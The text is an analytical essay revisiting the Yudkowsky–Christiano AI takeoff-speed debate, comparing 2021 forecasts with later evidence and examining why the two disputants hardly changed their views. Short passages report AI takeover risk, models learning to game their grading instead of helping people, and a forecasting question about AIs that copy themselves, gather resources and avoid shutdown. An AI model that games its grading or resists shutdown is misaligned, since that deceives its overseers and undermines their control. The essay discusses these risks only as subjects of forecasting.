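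The two men would also gain unequally from the test. Christiano gave slow takeoff a 70% chance in "Takeoff Speeds", and a reader working from Bensinger's description estimated that Yudkowsky gave slow takeoff 5% and fast takeoff 80%. With those figures, a slow takeoff would earn Christiano log₂(70 / 5), or 3.8 bits of credit, and a fast one would earn Yudkowsky log₂(80 / 30), or 1.4 bits. With Christiano's later estimate of 40–50% for fast takeoff, Yudkowsky would gain only about 0.8 bits, less than he got from the olympiad.

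### An offer at two to one

In another LessWrong discussion, a commenter offered to bet at 2:1 that Christiano's central prediction would prove false. The commenter thought AI would not be particularly transformative before it became extremely powerful. They argued that companies were scaling AI up much faster than it was producing economic value, and that the gap would widen once AI automated AI research. They would have been mildly surprised if the world economy doubled even once before growth became much faster.

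If the offer meant risking two dollars to win one, the commenter must have thought fast takeoff at least 67% likely. That isn't far from Christiano's estimate of 40–50%. The commenter also admitted that a bet would be hard to arrange because one side might not survive to collect.

The same commenter found it mildly surprising that progress so far had been smoother than expected, but thought the historical debate had hardly been about that. In the commenter's view, people had expected sudden change when AI became good enough to do AI research, and nobody had made particularly strong predictions about the years before.

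This is fair to the core of Yudkowsky's argument but too generous to what he wrote in 2021. He said then that events kept surprising gradualists, and he briefly counted the Atari program EfficientZero as evidence against Christiano. If he counts sudden progress before takeoff as evidence for his view, he also has to count smooth progress as evidence against it.

The other person in the exchange said that AI was already doing AI research, since it helped design chips, wrote code and produced training data. The commenter thought these examples were overstated or narrow. The other person replied that AI was already doing closer to 20% of their own work than 1%, and that they couldn't imagine a magical threshold between automating 99.99% of it and all of it.

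A small model shows how much this proves. Say that AI does a share *a* of the work, *s* times as fast as people, and people do the rest at their usual speed:

time needed = (1 − a) + a / s

If AI does the work it automates 1,000 times as fast (*s* = 1,000), automating 20% of the work makes the whole 1.25 times as fast. Automating 90% makes it about 10 times as fast, 99.99% about 909 times, and 100% exactly 1,000 times. The step from 99.99% to 100% is small, but most of the acceleration comes between 90% and 99.99%. If AI crosses that range in a month, the result will feel like a threshold to anybody living through it, because research can speed up sharply even while AI's share of the work rises smoothly.

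### The 2021 forecasts at the end of 2026

By late 2026, readers had more evidence to compare with the logs. Christiano had expected trillions of dollars to go into AI by the time it mattered, while Yudkowsky's example of a decisive commitment was a boardroom investing $100 million. The economist Jason Furman, in *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), describes data centre construction as set to be among the largest peacetime investment booms in American history.

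Christiano had also been willing to bet on single training runs costing $1 billion, but it is less certain that these have happened. Jared Kaplan wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that Anthropic trained most of its 2026 models with fewer than 10²⁶ operations. On chips that do 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second and rent for $4 an hour, 10²⁶ operations would cost about $280 million. Other companies may have spent more on one run. Yudkowsky's objection that money going into a field doesn't show anyone has funded the part that matters also still stands.

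Revenue is the clearest success for Christiano's general view. The writer Benjamin Todd reported in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026) that OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annualised revenue by July. Yudkowsky had expected regulation to block most such profits, although he allowed that AI companies might make money in some lightly regulated niche, such as translation.

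But Christiano's number was far too low. If Codex had earned $10 million in 2021 and doubled every year, it would have reached $320 million in 2026. One per cent of $100 billion is already three times that. Yudkowsky had offered to bet that Codex's revenue would not follow Christiano's curve, and he would almost certainly have won if they had applied the bet to AI coding in general. So the re-reader who credited Christiano on revenue was right about the direction, but the credit holds only if we ignore the one figure he gave.

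AI's effect on output is still small. Furman estimates that building data centres has raised American output by about 0.3%, and calls the signs of productivity gains from AI "debatable and not large". *U.S. economy grew at rapid 4.3% pace in third quarter* (2026), from the news site Axios, reports fast growth, but at that rate the economy would take more than 16 years to double. Yudkowsky forecast growth near 5% until the end.

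AI revenue can be large while its effect on world output is still small, because $100 billion is less than a thousandth of world output. Christiano's simple model, in which AI output triples every year while human output stays the same, gives a rough timetable. Starting from that share in mid-2026, AI output would equal human output around the end of 2032, when the first one-year doubling of total output would begin. The four years that decide the test would not start until the end of 2028. Revenue from two companies is a poor measure of everything AI produces, but even ten times as much AI output would make these dates only about two years earlier.

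AI has changed coding more than it has changed the wider economy. Anthropic reported that its model Claude wrote over 90% of the company's code contributions in September, according to the news outlet Infobae (*Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September*, 2026). That figure measures how far AI has come, not how steadily it progressed. The steady rise in time horizons is better evidence for Christiano's smooth curve.

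In a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development, Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26% of the company's research and development work in August, up from under 1% in February. In the model above, a 26% share makes research at most 1.35 times as fast. The rise is much more striking than the level, since a 26-fold increase in six months means the share doubled about every five or six weeks. That pace can't last long, because the share can't exceed 100%.

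| | Christiano in 2021 | Yudkowsky in 2021 | Late 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Investment | Trillions of dollars by the time AI matters | Money may miss the part that matters | One of the largest peacetime booms in US history | Christiano ahead; whether the money is in the right place is undecided |
| Revenue | Large profits first; Codex doubling yearly from under $10 million | Regulation blocks most profits; no smooth curve | $100 billion a year for two companies | Christiano on direction; his figure was far too low |
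| Visible economic effect | Very large, years before overwhelming AI | Growth near 5% until the end | About 0.3% added to US output by data centres | Undecided |
| Coding | Steady improvement | Stagnation or a leap, neither very surprising | Over 90% of Anthropic's code contributions | Christiano, mildly |
| AI speeding up AI research | Starts at about the human pace, then ever shorter doublings | "Mediocre" a month or an hour before "great" | 26% of Anthropic's research work led by AI, from under 1% six months earlier | Undecided |

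Christiano leads on the rows about the approach to takeoff. The last row is closest to what the two men disagreed about. By August 2026, AI that was mediocre at AI research had existed for well over a month, which counts against the shortest of Yudkowsky's intervals. But Christiano's view requires a gap of years before AI becomes great at it, and a share that grows 26-fold in half a year makes such a gap seem less likely than it did in 2021.

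### Christiano's warning in November 2026

In November 2026 Christiano told an audience in Toronto that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years", as Forbes Australia reported in *"Sock puppets"* (2026). A reader who remembers that he expected a slow takeoff could easily take this as a concession to Yudkowsky.

It isn't one, because the statement is about when AI might take over, and the debate was about what would happen in the years beforehand. Christiano had said in 2021 that the risk from misaligned AI was nearly independent of takeoff speed. In Toronto, he described the danger that training rewards models for high scores rather than for helping people, and that they are learning to game the grading. That could happen in a fast or slow takeoff.

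The three years fit poorly with his test. If AI took over by the end of 2029 and then doubled output within a year, growth would first have to reach about the 37% a year worked out above for the takeoff to count as slow. Christiano might accept that the takeoff would be fast, since he had already raised his probability of a fast takeoff by the doubling test to 40–50%. He might also expect a takeover to come before the economy changes much, as Kokotajlo had argued it could. The sentence from Toronto doesn't show which view he holds, so readers can't use it to judge how far he has moved on takeoff speed.

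Shlegeris had a related dispute in 2025 with defenders of a MIRI essay on the dangers of superintelligence. He objected that the essay implicitly assumed a very fast takeoff. If AI about as capable as people exists for several years before superintelligence, researchers can study it, use it for alignment research and perhaps defend themselves with it. One critic of the essay thought three years of this would make AI takeover about three times less likely. A defender compared AI to a young dragon that will one day be strong enough to burn the city. Whether it matures in a day or a decade, its owners must apply what they learned while it was harmless to a dragon that can kill them, and they can't test beforehand whether the lessons carry over. Shlegeris agreed that the risk never disappears, but saw no reason to think the lessons would probably fail to carry over.

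### Weeks, months or years

The defender who asked what difference "a 3 year window" would make was using a different scale from Yudkowsky's in his 2008 debate with Hanson, where he defined "fast" as weeks or hours rather than years or decades. In an older essay, Scott Alexander described a hard takeoff as one in which an AI is as smart as a cow on 1 January and by 1 February has proved the Riemann hypothesis and started building a ring around the sun.

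Several people in Shlegeris's thread thought newcomers had forgotten how fast the old scenarios were. One, who had worked at MIRI, remembered the claim as being that AI would go from almost incapable of intellectual work to able to overpower humanity within days, weeks or months, and thought many of the group's other predictions made sense only on that assumption. Another commenter wrote that the curve would still be close to vertical even if the step from village idiot to Einstein took another ten years, with two major breakthroughs and a period of stagnation. A five-year gap between those two levels would therefore count as a success by the second commenter's standard, but not by the first's.

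Christiano's essay says that slow takeoff means AI has a larger impact sooner. In the 2021 log, Yudkowsky called this disingenuous. He said people who expect a slow takeoff usually expect the large impact to come later, counting from the present, and that it comes "earlier" only relative to superintelligence. In a correct graph, the slow line would start to rise a little before the fast one peaks and reach its own high point afterwards. By that graph, early revenue from AI doesn't by itself favour Christiano, because it could mean either that takeoff is gradual or that everything is happening sooner.

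The LessWrong post *COT Scaling Implies Slower Takeoff Speeds* shows how far the usage of "takeoff" had drifted. It concerns chain of thought, the text that newer models write while working out an answer, and claims that developers can preview the next model by giving the present one 100 times as much computing power to think with. If so, a slightly worse version always comes first, as Christiano expected, and a dangerous ability should show up in an expensive trial before it becomes cheap. Critics replied that no amount of thinking would let GPT-2 solve hard competition problems, and that a discovery that made AI 100 times more efficient would break the pattern.

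In the comments, the post's author called the transition from subhuman to superhuman AI "slow" if it took months or years, and "fast" if it took hours or days. Another commenter expected self-improvement to take months rather than years, and called that a "sharp" takeoff for most purposes. The two were using opposite labels for a takeoff lasting a few months. Replacing "slow" with "continuous" doesn't remove the ambiguity, since a continuous process can also be fast.

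Astral Codex Ten's *Davidson On Takeoff Speeds* makes this point with Mount Everest, whose slopes are continuous but too steep for anyone to want to ski down. The researcher Tom Davidson predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI that can do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI that can do them all, and at most another year to reach significantly superhuman AI. That is slow by the standard of 2008, but the doubling test could classify it as slow or fast, depending on how much work AI did beforehand. If employers adopt AI at once, its share of the work rises evenly, and displaced workers move into the remaining jobs, then output is proportional to 1 / (1 − share) and doubles within the second year. If AI did no work at all three years before the 20% mark, ordinary growth of 3% a year adds just enough to complete a four-year doubling first, and the takeoff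 counts as slow. If AI already did a tenth of the work by then, output less than doubles over those four years, and the takeoff counts as fast, even though AI had mattered for longer.

In *Thomas Larsen's Shortform* (2026), Larsen concluded that "fast" and "slow" takeoff are bad concepts. He called the doubling test arbitrary and saw no reason to consider the worlds that pass it separately. He also thought the terms imply other claims, such as that in a slow takeoff people will recognize the danger or alignment will be much easier. He would rather ask when AI will automate coding, all AI research and nearly the whole economy, and how far apart those dates will be.

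One reply agreed that the names were bad but defended the contrast between smooth and sharp progress, which had been one of the main points of disagreement in AI safety for about ten years. It warned that asking for dates would replace an argument about how AI works with shallow forecasting. That objection applies to single dates but much less to the intervals between them, which measure takeoff speed between observable events. If Anthropic's 90% figure counts as automated coding, the first of Larsen's intervals had begun by September 2026.

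## Why the speakers hardly moved

Rafael Harth, who ran the survey of readers, reported that the two speakers had hardly changed their views, while his respondents moved almost a point towards Yudkowsky on a nine-point scale. The record mostly supports him, but it is limited because nobody asked Yudkowsky and Christiano for probabilities before and after they talked.

The one good comparison for Christiano is his probability of a fast takeoff, as the doubling test defines it. He put it at 30% when he wrote "Takeoff Speeds", and he was still "at like 30%" in the comments under the log of his debate with Yudkowsky, published in November 2021. In those comments he also gave perhaps 10–20% to the more abrupt world Yudkowsky imagined. He raised the first figure and lowered the second only later. Yudkowsky gave no probability for either kind of takeoff, so any change in his view has to be judged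 from his words.

Both men did change their minds about particular facts. Christiano doubled both his estimate of how far ahead of schedule DeepMind's Go program was and his probability of an olympiad gold. Under the November log, he wrote that the doubling test set a threshold beyond any plausible historical precedent. A commenter pointed to estimates of past output that showed growth speeding up about that sharply twice, around the time of the agricultural revolution. Christiano agreed he was wrong and corrected the sentence, but left the 30% unchanged.

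Different starting probabilities explain part of the contrast with readers. An argument that doubles the odds takes someone from 50% to 67%, but someone at 5% only to 9.5%. Harth's respondents started near the middle on average, so even a modest argument would visibly shift them, while a real shift in Yudkowsky's view could be too small to notice. This doesn't explain why Christiano hardly moved, since the same argument would have taken him from 30% to 46%.

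### EfficientZero, read two ways

On 19 October 2021, Yudkowsky posted a link in the chat and called it "an iota of evidence" for Christiano's view. His later references to it suggest it was a graph of record results on AI benchmarks. Two weeks later he posted the paper on EfficientZero, a program that plays Atari games, which he said would falsify Christiano's view of present-day AI if its result was real. He thought this kind of program was the part of the field closest to AGI, and that DeepMind had put substantial effort into its own version.

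DeepMind's version was MuZero, which learns how a game works and then plans by searching through possible moves. EfficientZero had used 100,000 frames of play and MuZero 200 million, so the gain in efficiency could in principle have been 2,000-fold, although MuZero also seemed to play better. Rohin Shah noted that EfficientZero's scores were 2.7 to 2.8 times the previous best. Yudkowsky thought the ratio of scores was meaningless. He wanted to know how many frames the older method would have needed to play equally well, and Christiano agreed that frames were the natural unit.

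Christiano then went through what he would need to know before calling the result a surprise. One thing was the size of the gain. Gwern estimated that it was fourfold, which seemed to Christiano in line with the two previous years.

Christiano also checked whose record EfficientZero had beaten. It belonged to SPR, a program from a much smaller academic group, and MuZero hadn't held the record even when it came out. SPR learned to predict more about the next frame than MuZero did, but it didn't search ahead. EfficientZero combined the two approaches. Christiano thought an academic asked beforehand would have expected the combination to need much less play, and would have said that MuZero's search was simply hard to build.

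The remaining question was how hard anyone had already tried to get systems to learn from little play. If DeepMind had worked at least as hard on this and got nowhere, Christiano would have given a similar project only a 10–20% chance of big progress, and its success would have counted against him. If DeepMind hadn't tried, the success would have been much less surprising. Beth Barnes, who was also in the chat, asked a friend at DeepMind, who said that the company had tried the main idea before it was concentrating on data efficiency, found that it didn't help, and apparently ignored it for a while.

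Christiano's view looked to Yudkowsky like a theory that had to "defy or excuse" each awkward result. Christiano answered that he was just giving probabilities, and that a fourfold jump becomes less likely as more people work on a problem and as past progress gets slower, but never impossible. A critic who cites one event to which Christiano gave a 10% chance gains little unless they gave it a higher chance themselves, and that higher forecast scores worse in the other 90% of cases, when nothing dramatic happens.

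Yudkowsky replied that if progress can jump in neglected areas of AI, as Christiano's defence held, AGI might come from a neglected area too. Christiano agreed that his view depended on this not happening. He expected the research leading to transformative AI to be far more crowded than work on language models was in 2021, and he estimated that EfficientZero's area was more than a thousand times too neglected to compare. By this point the two agreed on the unit and mostly agreed on the size of the gain. They still disagreed about whether Atari research in 2021 resembled the last years before AGI, and further measurements of Atari programs could not have settled that.

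Yudkowsky also pointed out that if EfficientZero didn't count because there was little money in Atari, then neither did most of the graph he had posted in Christiano's favour. But Christiano had said that the result should be weighed against all the times people failed to crush an earlier record, which treats jumps and smooth results alike. The objection would be serious if he had thrown the result out altogether.

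On 5 November, Holden Karnofsky cleared up the confusion by asking why the conversation hadn't paused at the fourfold estimate. He thought successive gains of 4, 2 and 100 would have shocked Christiano, but gains of 4, 2 and 4 should have led Yudkowsky to say "never mind". Yudkowsky said the confusion was probably his fault, since he had first assumed a gain of ten to a hundred times. That afternoon he agreed that a fourfold gain over two years didn't challenge Christiano's view at all, and so withdrew the claim of falsification he had made two days earlier.

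Yudkowsky conceded "a Bayes point" three weeks later, after Christiano listed three things that favoured his own view. The gain was smaller than Yudkowsky had first believed, DeepMind had similar results of its own, and DeepMind had apparently not cared much about this measure. Christiano said that if only one of these had happened, he would have moved towards Yudkowsky. He called the three together "not that big an update", though its exact size depends on probabilities that neither man gave. If Christiano's view made each event 70% likely, Yudkowsky's made each 50% likely, and the events were independent, all three together would favour Christiano by (0.7 / 0.5)³, or about 2.7 to 1. With 55% in place of 70%, they would favour him by only 1.3 to 1.

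### Worlds that look alike until late

One possible reason neither man changed his mind is that their theories predict nearly the same events until shortly before the end. Christiano said something similar on 21 September, in the log by Christiano and colleagues. He thought they both expected AI to look much like other technologies in the near future, and that each then assumed the end point that seemed natural to him.

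Ajeya Cotra sharpened the difference by asking how long an AI would need to foom without human help. For a system like GPT-3, that time is infinite. She suggested that Yudkowsky expected it to drop straight from infinite to quite short, whereas Christiano expected it to become long first and then keep shrinking. Christiano called this "probably the main important disagreement". But nobody can measure the time until somebody builds an AI that can improve itself unaided, and Christiano thought nobody would bother to build one while its self-improvement was still uselessly slow.

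Early evidence would be even scarcer if the end began the way Yudkowsky imagined it might. That November he was writing a story in which it starts with a paper from Google Brain, one of Google's AI laboratories. In his revised plan, the paper appears to report an improvement of only 20%, which would look ordinary to anyone following the benchmarks. The paper matters because another project can adapt its method so that an AI keeps learning while it runs, which hadn't worked before.

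A rough calculation shows how little the two could have learned from the news while they were talking. Yudkowsky had said that he would win back Christiano's small weekly points once every year or two. Suppose he expects a jump every 78 weeks on average, and Christiano expects one a tenth as often. The credit Christiano earns for each quiet week is:

log₂((1 − 1/780) / (1 − 1/78)) ≈ 0.017 bits

The period from 14 September to 27 November lasted about eleven weeks. Eleven quiet weeks would provide 0.18 bits of evidence for Christiano's view, enough to move an undecided observer from 50% to 53% in his favour. If these numbers are roughly right, events that autumn would have given two reasonable people almost no reason to change their minds.

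The two theories did differ on something researchers could have measured quite soon, which was how fast better software reduces the need for computing power. Yudkowsky said that having twice as much hardware might bring AGI forward by only three months or so. Christiano took this to mean that three months of software progress is worth a doubling of computing power, and his own guess was about a year. Over twelve months, software would give a sixteenfold gain at the first rate and a twofold gain at the second. Christiano cited an OpenAI graph showing that the computing power needed to reach a fixed standard in image recognition halved in a little over a year. He predicted that the computing power needed for other tasks would tend to fall by less than half per year. Yudkowsky was more confident in his prediction for the period just before AGI, but he expected the effect to be visible earlier.

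Christiano said this sounded like "the stuff of predictions", and it was a better test than most of the bets they discussed because it was numerical and about AI itself. But Cotra had meanwhile asked how much of Yudkowsky's view depended on the evolution of the human brain, and they discussed that instead. The theories therefore overlapped largely but not completely.

This explanation also doesn't account for the contrast with readers. Harth's respondents saw no new AI between their "before" and "after" ratings. They changed their views because of arguments that the speakers had also heard. The most likely reason for the difference is that many readers were hearing Yudkowsky's full case for the first time, whereas Christiano had known most of it for years.

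### Agreed figures, opposite lessons

The speakers may also have hardly moved because they had no common measure of progress. Their argument about Go seems to support this. Christiano measured progress in "stones", a traditional unit of handicap that he converted into Elo, a numerical rating of playing strength. Yudkowsky worried that someone had tried different measures in hindsight until AlphaGo looked predictable. Christiano replied that his graph dated from 2014, before AlphaGo existed.

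Christiano then reworked his estimate in Elo. Go programs had been gaining about 200 points a year, and DeepMind rated its best system about 3,200 points above the best program of 2012. That was 16 years of progress in about five years, or 11 years ahead of schedule. After allowing for extra hardware and inflated ratings, he settled on about ten. The argument over measurement ended in a large concession, but it had no visible effect on his view of takeoff. With EfficientZero, they agreed on the unit almost immediately, and that didn't change their views either. Arguing about measures took up a lot of their time, but it can't be the main reason they hardly changed their minds.

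They also drew opposite lessons from facts that neither disputed. In September 2021 the Chinese property company Evergrande was in trouble and share prices were falling. Yudkowsky had read about the company several weeks earlier. He asked why wise investors should make the economic effects of AI arrive early and smoothly if financial markets full of well-informed traders could react so late. Christiano told readers that the market had fallen 1.5% since Friday, after drifting down 2.5% over the two weeks before, and invited them to draw their own lesson. Yudkowsky called a 2% move noise and said he had meant the wider swings around Evergrande.

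Yudkowsky and Christiano also each took the evidence from animal brains as support for his own view. An elephant's brain weighs three to four times as much as a person's, and Yudkowsky argued that if intelligence came mainly from size, elephants or large dinosaurs should have reached human intelligence long before people did. Christiano pointed to birds, which are clever even though their brains are small and use little energy. He thought evolution's failure to produce brilliant elephants proved little, because evolution clearly doesn't build every brain that would be possible and useful. He called this a reductio of Yudkowsky's position, and Yudkowsky answered that he had thought it was a reductio of Christiano's.

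In these exchanges, the two seem to have trusted different kinds of reasoning. Christiano said he would predict how well AI will work from how well it works now and how fast it is improving. Yudkowsky reasoned about what must be going on inside a system. GPT-3 seemed to him to understand what it read, so he thought the same knowledge ought to be enough for really good machine translation, even if nobody yet knew how to get at it. He added that people might fail to notice this for an arbitrarily long time, which makes the idea very hard to refute with a graph of AI progress.

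This explanation fits the EfficientZero exchange better than a lack of common measures does, because it predicts that the two men would agree on the numbers but disagree about what they mean. It also resembles Ngo's diagnosis of his own debate with Yudkowsky. But it leaves open why neither man learned to use the other's method in months of talking, and whether a better-organised discussion would have helped them do so.

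### Eight weeks with moderators

In the first of two relevant studies, the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists and rewarded them for persuasive arguments as well as accurate forecasts. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, 2024) reports that the median AI expert gave a 3% chance of human extinction from AI by 2100, while the median superforecaster gave 0.38%. Neither group persuaded the other much.

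Scott Alexander objected that many participants had probably never met the arguments about AI extinction, and that a couple of months, shared with a dozen other questions, wasn't long enough to absorb them. FRI designed the second study partly to test such criticisms. In April and May 2023, it paired 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, with 11 people concerned about AI, mostly recommended by Open Philanthropy and others in the effective altruism community. They spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing on an online forum. Every two weeks, each participant had a call with someone from the other side. Both had to summarise the other's views and then look for cruxes. Moderators ran about 35 of these calls.

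The participants forecast the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100, which the study defined as extinction or an unrecoverable collapse of civilisation:

| | Sceptics | Concerned |
|---|---|---|
| Median hours of work | 80 | 31 |
| Median forecast before | 0.10% | 25% |
| Median forecast after | 0.12% | 20% |
| Mean forecast before | 0.54% | 28.4% |
| Mean forecast after | 0.46% | 23.8% |

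The sceptics' median rose while their mean fell, so it isn't clear that they moved towards the other side. The concerned group's forecasts fell, but three of the six people who lowered theirs credited how governments and the public had reacted to GPT-4's release. One of them went from 60% to 30% partly for this reason. Much of the modest convergence therefore came from outside events and might have happened without any discussion.

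Misunderstanding doesn't seem to have been the main obstacle. In a survey at the end of the study, each side could list the other's best arguments in much the same terms as the other side did. A commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary, *Results from an Adversarial Collaboration on AI Risk*, pointed out that the concerned group's list began with the claim that survival requires many things to go right, and that the sceptics' version of that list left it out. The omission matters less than it might seem, because Rosenberg and colleagues quote only one concerned participant making the claim.

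The search for cruxes produced about 250 ideas. Participants spent about ten minutes each on 33 of them, and FRI turned the most promising into four questions for longer study. One of the best questions was whether METR or a similar group would find, before 2030, that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. For the median pair of opponents, learning the answer would shrink their disagreement by roughly 5% on average, from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The near-term economic effects of AI, which Yudkowsky and Christiano had spent hours trying to bet on, were a weak crux.

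The authors give a mathematical reason for such small effects. By conservation of expected evidence, someone who gives catastrophe a 0.1% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever go above 1%. Likewise, someone who gives slow takeoff a 5% chance can't consistently think there is more than a 10% chance that their estimate will ever reach 50%. People who disagree this much should expect any single piece of evidence to leave most of their disagreement unresolved.

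FRI attributed most of the remaining disagreement to a difference in worldview. The sceptics assumed that the world usually changes slowly, while the concerned group started from the many species that died out after people arrived, and gave more weight to theoretical arguments with several steps. A commenter on FRI's summary offered an explanation other than worldview for the weight given to these arguments. Anyone predicting a break with history has to explain why the future will differ from the past, and that takes a long argument, whatever kind of argument they naturally prefer. Yudkowsky's way of reasoning may likewise be partly a result of his position, since he was arguing against a smooth historical record.

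In the study, as in the MIRI logs, informed people argued at length, mostly in writing, looked for events that would settle the matter, found only weak ones, and hardly moved. But FRI chose its participants because they disagreed about the danger, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano agreed that AI could kill everyone and disagreed about the years beforehand. FRI also recorded forecasts at the start and the end, paid people for their time, and made them summarise their opponents' views. The study had only 22 participants and no comparison group that just followed the news for eight weeks. It doesn't show what Yudkowsky would have done with a moderator, but removing most of the chat format's faults made so little difference that it is hard to believe the format was the main problem.

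Later results from the tournament also show why good near-term forecasts may not settle such disputes. The superforecasters had expected an AI to win olympiad gold in 2035 and the experts in 2030, and it happened in 2025. *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), found that participants had underestimated AI progress, superforecasters most of all. Yet FRI's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* found that the two groups were about equally accurate across the 38 questions on all subjects that had resolved by mid-2025. The AI questions give some reason to trust the experts more on AI, but how far this should carry over to forecasts for 2100 is still an open question, as FRI had said in 2024.

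The Forecasting Research Institute now also asks a standing panel for forecasts in repeated rounds. In *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the panel returned to a question from its first round in the summer of 2025. The rounds produce a dated series of answers, though not from a debate. Nobody collected such a series from the speakers in 2021.

### Bets, reputations and an audience

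The speakers might have moved more if they had spent less time looking for bets and more time giving reasons. Two of Christiano's remarks offer some support for this. When Yudkowsky first raised EfficientZero, Christiano said that explaining his view was slow going and he was inclined to give up. The next day he said he understood that Yudkowsky couldn't operate his model, and that he would rather just make predictions.

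Yudkowsky and Christiano spent about an hour on human evolution without trying to bet on anything. Yudkowsky said that humans needed a lot of general intelligence before it became useful. A thousand years ago they still weren't the fastest animals on Earth, so an investor interested only in speed would have put money into cheetahs. By the time humans could build anything faster, they had nearly taken over the planet. He argued that AGI might likewise attract little investment until very late, because it wouldn't yet be good at anything profitable.

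Christiano helped clarify the analogy by matching a series of human ancestors to a series of AGIs, and for several minutes the two kept confirming that they understood it the same way. Then Christiano said he cared about when AGI could replace the people who design robots, and not much about when it would make a better robot. Yudkowsky thought the world would have ended or be about to end by then. Christiano expected a mediocre version to come first and to be enormously valuable for research. After an hour of giving reasons, they had stated their disagreement much more clearly, but neither had changed his mind. Preparing a bet, however, had led Christiano to double his olympiad forecast, so betting was not obviously a worse use of their time than arguing.

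Reputation may also explain why the speakers hardly moved, since Yudkowsky had been defending his position in public since 2008 and Christiano since 2018. In *Reflections on adversarial collaboration from the adversaries*, Isch, Tetlock and Clark (2025) asked 29 scholars about research they had done with people who disagreed with them. About a third reported that someone had changed their beliefs, about a quarter reported no change, and the rest said it was complicated. One scholar said that people just open their minds "a little wider." None said the results favoured their opponent, and five complained that their opponent hadn't moved far enough.

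These scholars had all finished or nearly finished their projects, so they were probably more open-minded than most. They had also agreed on a test before they saw the data, whereas Yudkowsky and Christiano did so only for the olympiad. A third of the scholars reported some change, which is mildly encouraging for anyone who wants to turn arguments about AI into tests.

But public commitment can't be the whole explanation. FRI gave its participants aliases in the published report, and they hardly changed their views either. Yudkowsky and Christiano also both admitted mistakes in a chat they knew others would read. Yudkowsky may have been wary of conceding too much to a gradualist again. On 5 November he said that arguing with Hanson had made him much too conservative about how soon AI would arrive and how early it would generalise.

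FRI also found that one of the most informative cruxes for each group was whether its own peers would change their minds. This may partly explain why readers changed their views more easily than the speakers did. A reader who assumed Yudkowsky knew more about the subject could treat his confidence as evidence. Christiano already knew how confident Yudkowsky was and had considered the same questions for years.

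The audience explains the least. A speaker with an audience may be reluctant to back down, and both men did write for outsiders at times. Christiano labelled two remarks as being for readers' benefit, and Yudkowsky introduced some notes on EfficientZero by saying he expected a wider readership. But in those notes, which came in the same message as the "Bayes point", Yudkowsky told readers they could fairly suspect him of making similar mistakes when Christiano wasn't there to check. Most of the November log is also so full of jargon and half-finished thoughts that it reads as if the two were writing for each other.

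The evidence favours two of these explanations. Events in the autumn of 2021 could hardly have shown which theory was right, so the news didn't change either man's mind. Their arguments failed because each had his own idea of which past cases resemble AGI, and the other's examples didn't change it. FRI's participants showed the same pattern under much better conditions.

### Whether they were meant to move

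A defender of the conversations could reply that nobody should have expected the speakers to change each other's minds. Shah, for example, had hoped to learn a new way of thinking about AI. The logs could be worth publishing even if only readers learn from them.

*Why They Disagree* (2025) draws this distinction between helping observers understand a dispute and reconciling the people arguing, and contrasts its approach with intensive adversarial collaboration. It uses an automated method to extract the main arguments for optimism and pessimism about AI from interviews on the Lex Fridman podcast, then identifies the question each dispute depends on. It concludes, as FRI did, that people disagree mainly about causes and forecasts and much less about morals. Observers can apparently learn much of what such a collaboration reveals about a disagreement without the disputants taking part.

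This supports the idea that a public record can inform people who weren't part of the argument. It also suggests the logs took more effort than needed, since ordinary interviews may be enough to show where the sides differ. But an interview is less likely to show what happens when someone informed replies to one side's claim. In the EfficientZero exchange, readers can see Yudkowsky make a strong claim, see Christiano and Karnofsky question it, and find the date he withdrew it. This helps them judge how far to trust his first reaction to the next exciting paper.

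It is less certain whether many readers learned such things. Harth's survey shows that readers shifted their views, but people can do that without understanding what changed their minds, and one of his respondents couldn't state Yudkowsky's model after reading the whole transcript. FRI checked understanding by having each side state the other's arguments. Nobody gave readers of the logs a similar test, such as asking them to describe both positions and having Yudkowsky and Christiano mark the answers.
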